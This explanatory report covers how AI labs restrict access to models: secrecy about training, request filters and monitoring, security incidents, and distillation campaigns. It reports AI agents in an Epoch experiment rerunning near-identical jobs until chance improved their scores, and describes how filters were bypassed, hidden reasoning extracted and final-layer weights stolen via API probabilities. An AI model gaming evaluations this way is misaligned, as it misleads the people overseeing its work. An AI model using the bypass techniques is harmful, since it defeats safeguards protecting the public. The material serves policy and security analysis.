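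A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on about 8,000 problems, and its score on the AIME rose from 17% to 33%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80%. The Hong Kong team started from a model that Alibaba had trained and published, so its costs cover only the last stage of training. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from.

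Work by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University shows how much a paper can leave out. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the AIME after applying its method to a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers ran the published algorithm on the same starting model and got 30%. By March 2025 they had raised this to 50% with several changes, such as dropping problems that the model always or never solved, because these taught it nothing. They then published their code and data, so later teams did not have to repeat that work.

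### Knowing a method and making it work

AI agents may eventually do much of the work of turning a paper into a working method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on how well agents can invent a training method, along with further tests in which the agents already knew the answer. The target method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

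OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, adjusted for how much its changes slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, so Owen and Bye had to check the results and exclude those gains.

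Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these agents matched the original result.

The gap between Sol and Astra may reflect more than knowledge of the method, since Astra is also a newer model and may be better at research. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is fairer, but it covers only one model and one technique. The more reliable finding is that these agents could know a method and still fail to get its full benefit. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers had the same trouble at first with R1's algorithm. But agents are improving quickly, and as they get better at implementing papers, a published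 method will become more useful to a rival with few skilled staff.

### What labs now leave out

Leading labs used to publish much more about training. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, architecture, main data sources and computing budget. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all of these, citing competition and safety. The 2025 reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have many pages on tests and safeguards, but describe the training data only in broad terms and don't give the number of weights or the amount of computing used.

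In late 2026 two labs disclosed a few training details. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in November for the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that labs use the measure to help set limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures, noting that "Labs rarely share this kind of data". Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

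Under the assumptions in the calculation above, $10^{26}$ operations cost $139 million. As backslashN notes, citing a clarification from Anthropic, the figure includes the reinforcement learning after the first stage. The figure doesn't cover every model, and Nesov points out that the strongest may have used more.

Rivals can learn from the disclosure that efficient methods exist and that a frontier model may cost less than they thought, but not how to reproduce those methods. backslashN considers this bad news for plans to publish all algorithmic progress and rely on monitoring large groups of chips. The less computing a dangerous model needs, the more easily someone could train one on unmonitored chips. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt the company competitively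 but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

### When staff change jobs

Employees learn training details on the job and take that knowledge with them when they leave, even if they steal no files. Kaplan and McCandlish both worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before they helped found Anthropic in 2021, so they already knew how OpenAI had built a large language model and what had gone wrong along the way. Outsiders can't tell how much time this saved Anthropic, because its founders could also have worked out a great deal themselves.

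A lab has some chance of noticing that someone is copying its weights, because the file is very large, but a useful training trick may fit in a sentence. Documents leave more evidence than memory does. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. But if an engineer only remembers which data mixture worked, no log records it, and a new employer may not realise where the suggestion came from.

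Labs can ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements and sue those who break them, but must then prove that a rival learned a method from them rather than through its own research. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Britain allows some, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff there to stay out of the industry for up to a year. If efficiency improves sixfold in that time, many of the specific tricks they know will be out of date, though their judgement about which experiments are worth trying will last longer.

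A lab can also tell each team only what it needs to know. That limits what any one person can take away, but it slows research, because people can't build on results they haven't heard of.

None of these measures lets a lab take back details it has shared, whereas a lab that keeps a finding private can still publish it later. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving weight to this asymmetry when the consequences are very uncertain. Shevlane notes that researchers who publish a conference paper have no control over how readers use their ideas and can only expect to be cited.

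### Secrecy and outside checks

The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 had a reasonable complaint, because researchers need details to find mistakes in each other's work. Safety researchers need them too. For example, they must know what was in the training data to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen it before. Wasil and colleagues accept that strict policies may shut out people who could find dangerous flaws.

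Policymakers also make worse rules when they lack basic figures. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. IT之家 reports that McCandlish now says a threshold at that level could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June 2026. Legislators could have seen the problem sooner if labs had published their computing budgets.

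A lab can share details with selected evaluators without publishing them, but it may then control what the evaluators disclose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, but its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

Anthropic gave METR even more sensitive material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still say that the company had made cuts and whether its findings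 depended on the removed material. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, though they couldn't check the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. Using several organisations would let them catch each other's mistakes and make it harder for a lab to favour a lenient one. But each evaluator is another person who knows the training details and may later work for a rival.

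Labs now tend to withhold both the computing budget and the algorithm used to train a model, though the budget is better suited to publication. Publishing it would help regulators a good deal and give competitors no technique to copy, while publishing a working algorithm with its settings can save a rival months of work.

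## Prompting access

A customer with prompting access can do a lot with a model without having its weights or knowing how the lab trained it. Every request passes through software that the provider runs, so the provider can check, refuse or record it.

### What happens to a request

A programmer who asks Anthropic's Fable 5 to find security flaws in some code may want to repair the flaws or use them in an attack.

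The request arrives with a login or an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the paying account. The service checks that the account is valid, is in a permitted country and may use this model. It also tracks the account's usage. Usage limits divide computing power among customers and restrict how much a thief can do with a stolen account.

The lab learns little about the user from these checks. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic described five cases in which users got around its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their biological research.

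Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. In every conversation, a small program called a probe checks the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of an attack. If the probe finds any, it passes the conversation to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model mainly on long, multi-step AI agent tasks, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

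The programmer's request would probably trigger the filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filters block plainly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as searching for security flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. As a result, the filters turn away many honest programmers. The margin helps because many tricks for getting past a filter work only slightly, so they usually unlock something harmless.

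If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. The lab can also steer the model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the software adds before the user's message. In Anthropic's tests, the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones. The company largely fixed this in its own app by changing the system prompt. Companies that use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get the fix.

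Another filter can check the answer while the model writes it. Anthropic's online history of its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for a filter that updates its score with each new fragment of text. Such a filter can stop a harmful answer partway, and users don't have to wait for the complete answer to be checked.

Slower checks run after the user has the answer. Under the same plan, a cheap model scans conversations and a stronger model examines anything suspicious. The lab can then close the account. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for attack tools such as malware. A banned user can try to open another account.

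### One set of weights, several products

The lab can vary every one of these steps from one user to another except the refusal training, which is part of the weights. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it released a single set of weights as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anyone can sign up for Fable 5. Mythos 5 went only to a few vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. Fable 5 has new filters covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its answers, and the development of leading AI models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts the filters that would hinder these organisations' work.

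When one of Fable 5's new filters triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. So the programmer looking for security flaws gets an answer from Opus 4.8, while a Glasswing partner with the same request gets one from Mythos 5. Anthropic tested both models, and the gap between them depends on the task:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
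|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% of flaws | 78.1% of flaws |
| Find a flaw without hints and use it to write to the computer's memory | 32.4% of targets | 18.2% of targets |
| Build an attack on part of the Chrome browser from a known flaw | 10.75 of 16 steps | 5.56 of 16 steps |

Fable 5's users therefore lose little when they want to reproduce a known flaw but much more when they want to build an attack, which is roughly the division Anthropic wanted.

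The filters flagged 407 of the 410 attempts in the Chrome test, but only after an average of 27 rounds of work, so the model had usually started the task by then. Unlike a real attacker, nobody in the test tried to hide what they were doing. Separately, Anthropic had people try to break the filters and concluded that doing so was extremely difficult but not impossible.

OpenAI first withheld GPT-2's full abilities by releasing a smaller model. Filters are a more precise way to withhold an ability, because Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when its filters aren't triggered.

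A lab can also lift filters for one subject at a time. Anthropic is opening the model's biological abilities to vetted researchers, separately from the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that care is needed because the same abilities that can help develop a new medical treatment could also help someone make a weapon. The 2024 plan set two criteria for partners who need different safeguards: how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their use is.

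Products like these differ only in their settings and in who has an account, so one wrong setting can give ordinary users the unfiltered version.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic made an error of this kind with its earlier models. Contractors at outside firms talk to its models and rate the answers, and Anthropic uses the results to improve the models. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

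The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters had flagged, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation afterwards without going back to the raw transcripts.

The contractors were authorised users, so this was a failure of safeguards and did not in itself spread the models to outsiders. But the vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even a would-be weapon-maker with basic technical training. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it.

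Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people sent during the gap. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose.

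This is only partly reassuring, because staff read just 30 of those 378 conversations, and a contractor with bad intentions would have had good reason to seek red-teaming work, where dangerous questions are part of the job. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic also argues that real help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained use, while most of the conversations were short. That is some reassurance, but each person averaged about 2,700 exchanges, enough to spread a project over many short conversations.

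Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. In February 2026 it rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the vendors' platforms, and it has since corrected that rating to low.

### What the lab keeps and what it gives away

Anthropic could do this review only because it still had the conversations. A lab that hosts its model can see how people use it, including some uses that nobody would report. From January to June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. In 12,614 of these reports, software had matched a file to known abuse material.

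A company can hold the data without anyone looking at it. Even for use inside Anthropic, automated monitoring covers all of some kinds of traffic and almost none of others. According to ai.rud.is, one category, sampled at 0.2%, included all the cybersecurity incidents that had led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models. Researchers read about 50 cases a week.

Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which a hospital or law firm might want for confidentiality. But some misuse is visible only across many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, so these customers will have less privacy if they use those models.

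Hosting also lets the lab change a product after release. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. Users didn't have to install anything, and none could keep using the old filter. However, the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

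The lab can also withdraw access to the model. A contract for schools, for example, lets Anthropic end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality. It restored access on 1 July.

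The lab can't control what users do with an answer after sending it. It may see a request for code but not whether the user runs the code, or on whose computer. The user can also pass the answer on to people who have never had an account.

Withdrawing access works best against people who still need the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Without Claude, the group would have to do that work some other way, but it would keep its existing malware and the hundreds of gigabytes of data it had stolen. Someone who needed only one answer, such as a method for making a poison, would lose nothing once they had it. Filters have to block such requests the first time, because banning the user afterwards would be too late to prevent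 the harm.

### Keys in the wrong hands

The lab can withdraw access only if it knows that the wrong people have it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had just released only to a small group of partners because of its skill at cyberattacks. On 22 April, Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor.

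According to The Next Web's account of the Risk Report, the contractors' route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without filters to block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain any weights or customer data.

Anthropic shut off the model in ninety minutes, which is fast, and it could not have done so if the contractors had taken the weights. Its detection was poor, though. The contractors had already used the model for weeks, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find out without the tip. The contractors were also insiders of a sort. Anthropic had chosen its partners for Mythos Preview carefully, but the model spread through people who worked for other companies on a different task.

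Criminals can also steal keys from customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic describes break-ins by people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In several, the thieves took victims' AI keys from the victims' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain and continued their attack on a nonprofit, and one of them kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

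Vetting the customer more carefully would not have prevented this, because the key leaked from the customer's supplier. The attackers' requests also came from a legitimate account, so a lab has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed, which means comparing requests over days or weeks. Anthropic says this is the only way it caught several attacks that used compromised accounts or keys, and gives this as one of its reasons for keeping data for 30 days.

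Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the period it studied. The stolen key therefore gave the attackers a weaker model with its usual safeguards. A Glasswing partner's key would be far more useful to them, because requests made with it would skip the cyber filters no matter who sent them. A lab can reduce this risk by making such keys work only from the partner's network.

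Some outsiders get access without stealing it, through accounts that resellers control. In each of these cases, the lab can cut outsiders off by disabling the account or key, but keeping them out permanently is harder because they may find another key.

### When a customer's customers use the model

Passed-on use is harder to define when a selected party is supposed to serve other people. Suppose Anthropic approves a security company for Mythos 5, and the company builds a service that checks other firms' software. When a thousand clients upload their code, the company's servers forward it to Anthropic under the company's key and send back the answers. The clients are then using Mythos 5, though Anthropic never selected them.

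If Anthropic knew about the service and agreed to it, it has let the company help choose who gets access, much as it let vendors choose contractors. The clients are then among the selected parties, though Anthropic may not know their names. If the company hid the service, the clients are outsiders and this is passed-on use. The requests could look identical in both cases, so Anthropic can't tell which one it is from its logs alone.

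The design of the service matters at least as much as the permission. If the service accepts only code that clients have proved they own, and returns only a list of flaws with suggested repairs, clients get a narrow part of what Mythos 5 can do. If the company gives them a chat box instead, they get nearly all of it without the cyber filters, because the exemption covers everything sent with the company's key. The company would have to replace the filters that Anthropic had lifted. Anthropic acknowledges that it can monitor use at other companies much less well than its own internal use.

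Even with Fable 5, developers take over some of the lab's decisions. When a filter triggers in the main API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can instead have a weaker model answer. Their software receives a record of the switch, but they decide what to show their customers, who may not know which model answered.

Access is also more awkward to withdraw. If one client misuses the security company's service, Anthropic can cut off the company and all thousand clients, or it can ask the company to find the culprit. The company could make this easier by attaching a coded identifier to each client's requests. Anthropic could then spot a suspicious pattern and ask the company to remove one client, without learning who the other 999 are. This works only if the company is honest and knows its own clients.

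### Available and accessible

Companies that build on a model also make it easier to use. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish what a developer makes available from what people can actually use, and argue that ease of use can affect a model's benefits and risks as much as its formal release does. Whether people can use a model depends on resources such as chips and money, the technical skill it requires, and how well it suits their language and purpose.

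A closed model can reach more people than one whose weights anyone may download, because running a large model requires expensive chips. The chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000. In early 2025, Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. At that price, ignoring the smaller charge for inputs, $200,000 would have bought about 13 billion tokens, enough for a million a day for 36 years. Many services also offer limited free use of their models.

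Prompting access widens harmful use as well as legitimate use. Solaiman and colleagues cite cases of people consulting popular chat services in connection with terrorist attacks, and of people using early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to produce malicious code. More recently, Anthropic reported from its own investigations that individuals and small groups had used Claude to run campaigns against several victims at once, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

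Chat services have more users than downloaded weights, but those users face filters, monitoring and the chance of a ban. People who run downloaded weights can avoid all three, and this smaller group probably includes more of the people with the skill and money to do serious damage. An easy interface therefore matters most for harms that an unskilled person can do with a few answers that the filters miss.

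The argument also weakens once someone builds an easy interface for open weights. People could use Llama 3.1 405B without buying $200,000 of chips, because it was also available through an API at about $16 per million output tokens, close to the price of Claude. Solaiman and colleagues describe simple apps, built on image generators, that people have used to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of minors. An app like this that runs on downloaded weights is as easy to use as a hosted service, but the lab that trained the model can't monitor its use or shut it down.

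## Copying a model through its answers

A developer with prompting access receives only a model's answers, but can use them to train another model. This process, called distillation, gives the new model (the student) some of the abilities of the original (the teacher) without copying the teacher's weights, which never leave the lab.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that labs often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model against its terms of service. Fortune (2026), covering Anthropic's accusations, asked where standard industry practice begins.

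### From answers to a second model

Suppose a developer wants its own model to get better at mathematics. It gathers a large set of problems, sends each one to a stronger model through the API, and stores the replies. Where it can check the answers, it throws out the wrong ones. It then fine-tunes its own model on the remaining pairs of problems and answers.

The fine-tuning works token by token. At each point in a stored answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that the teacher wrote more likely. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training reduces the quantity

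$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

After enough examples, the student model solves new problems in a similar way because it has learned general methods, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result.

The answers are cheap. At $15 per million tokens, 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each would cost a developer $60,000. The developer must also pay for the fine-tuning and needs a good model to start from.

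DeepSeek tested this with its own model, R1, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The fine-tuned model solved 73% of the AIME problems, while R1 solved 80%. The same Alibaba model solved 47% when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The 73% is close to the best an outsider could expect, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and could ask it unlimited questions.

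The student is still a different model, with its own architecture and earlier training, and it learns about the teacher only from its answers to the prompts that someone sent. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

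Reasoning seems to transfer more widely than facts. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a leading model can help a student model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The student doesn't get the teacher's filters or monitoring. It may imitate some of the teacher's refusals, but its developer can delete refusals from the training data.

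### What token probabilities give away

Many early APIs returned the model's probabilities for possible next tokens along with its text. Customers used these probabilities to judge how confident the model was, and they also help train a student model. If the teacher writes "sofa", the probabilities can show that "couch" was almost as likely, which the text alone doesn't.

They can even reveal some of the teacher's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using a fact about the last step of a language model's computation. By that step, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, $h$. It multiplies this by a fixed matrix of weights, $W$, to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

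$$z = Wh$$

A standard formula then turns the scores $z$ into probabilities. The vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens while the hidden vector has only 2,048 numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. In a tiny model with three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one flat plane. Someone who collects enough of these points can detect the plane and conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

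The same reasoning works at full size. Let $d$ be the length of the hidden vector. An outsider collects scores for more than $d$ different prompts and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then

$$Q = WH$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its columns vary. The rank of $Q$ is at most $d$, and normally equals $d$ if the prompts are varied. Rounding errors add slight variation in other directions, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions and measures how much the data varies along each. Ordered from largest to smallest, the measurements drop sharply after the first $d$, so counting those before the drop gives the hidden size.

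The decomposition also yields a matrix equal to $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The scores can't reveal $G$, because

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

An outsider therefore recovers the final layer up to a linear transformation, like a map with the right shape but unknown axes.

OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to work out the other tokens' probabilities. For less than $20, they extracted the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they did not publish, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000.

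Babbage's final layer contains about 100 million weights. If babbage is the 1.3-billion-weight model with the same hidden size in the GPT-3 paper, the attack recovered about 8% of its weights. The final layer alone is not enough to run the model. The hidden size, which OpenAI had not meant to share through the API, may be more useful to a rival.

Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs, and OpenAI stopped customers' score adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned. Many providers have since restricted access to probabilities because of this risk, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

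### Why labs hide the reasoning

A reasoning trace is valuable training data because a student model can learn from it how to break up a problem, notice a mistake and start again. It learns little about the method from the final answer alone. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of these traces since o1, and Anthropic and Google now do the same.

Anthropic's API also returns an encrypted reference to the full trace, so the model can continue its reasoning in the next turn without revealing it to the customer. Agents also write short explanations between actions, such as why they are about to open a file, and these need protection too. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 uses a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to paraphrase explanations that are between 50 and 500 tokens long.

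Hiding a model's reasoning makes it less useful to honest users. A programmer trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file, for example, sees only a shortened paraphrase of its reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, regrets this loss but accepts it for the sake of preventing distillation.

Rivals have sometimes recovered the hidden text anyway. According to Anthropic, one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, got Claude to turn its encrypted references back into readable reasoning. Another common way to extract the reasoning is to edit the parts of a conversation that come before it, and Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this with Fable 5.1.

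### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made its first large accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. That month, OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

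In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28.8 million responses, a figure that Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, rounds down. Its September report covered seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers. These are its minimum counts for each developer:

| Developer | February disclosure | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
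| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The February and September counts don't overlap, since all the September periods began after the February announcement. But the June and September counts for Alibaba may well overlap, so adding them could count the same activity twice. If the activity disclosed in June took place in May or June, the 151 million could include some or all of the 28.8 million.

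A count of exchanges overstates how many answers a student model imitated, because some exchanges served other purposes. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. In February, Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, which supplies the reward signal for reinforcement learning. These uses could still help a rival build a better model.

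The campaigns were still large enough for distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August Risk Report treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they also produce a real improvement in areas such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. Even DeepSeek's February total was 15 times that number.

On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Unlike Anthropic's list, theirs includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

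The advisory's list of distilled models doesn't fit its dates. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the models released within the stated period for the updated versions of R1 and V3 that it released during 2025. The list therefore can't show that distillation explains the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

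The advisory also names GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Moonshot had no access restriction to get around. The agencies further allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report says only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu.

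Only selected parties can use Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil either model. Rivals can still get much of Mythos 5's ability through Fable 5, except in subjects that Fable 5's filters block. When contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April, thezvi worried most that it would be used for distillation.

### Resellers and unwitting users

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accused developers went through resellers. These proxy services, also known as transfer stations, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from companies. They sell access to anyone who can't or won't buy it directly. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' ordinary ones.

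Some resellers also save their users' conversations without permission and sell them to developers as training data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from such resellers, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. MiniMax's service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none of its own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect those models' answers. A programmer who buys cheap access to Claude from a reseller may therefore be unknowingly helping to train a competitor.

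Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and used Claude to answer their own customers. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Anthropic over ten days and showed Claude's replies to people who thought they were using Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools.

This is an unusual kind of passed-on use, because the outsiders didn't know whose model they were using. One of them, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, asked a model they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Another worked with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry and exposed passwords for a government database. Anthropic would not have chosen either of them as a customer, and they probably didn't mean to send their data to an American company.

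Spreading requests over many accounts makes them hard to spot. Moonshot's relay used 5,380 accounts, so each one handled fewer than six requests a day on average. Alibaba used each account far more heavily. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

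### How much distillation contributes

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation "the critical core" of these firms' development of AI models, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is good evidence that the firms find distillation worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the firms have the data to do so.

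DeepSeek disputed the earliest version of the charge. During peer review for *Nature* in 2025, it said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model's training data included web pages with AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) says that DeepSeek's side rebutted the allegations before new ones appeared in 2026.

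Javaheri and colleagues also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems for both. Reinforcement learning did better for almost every model they tried. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them more reliably.

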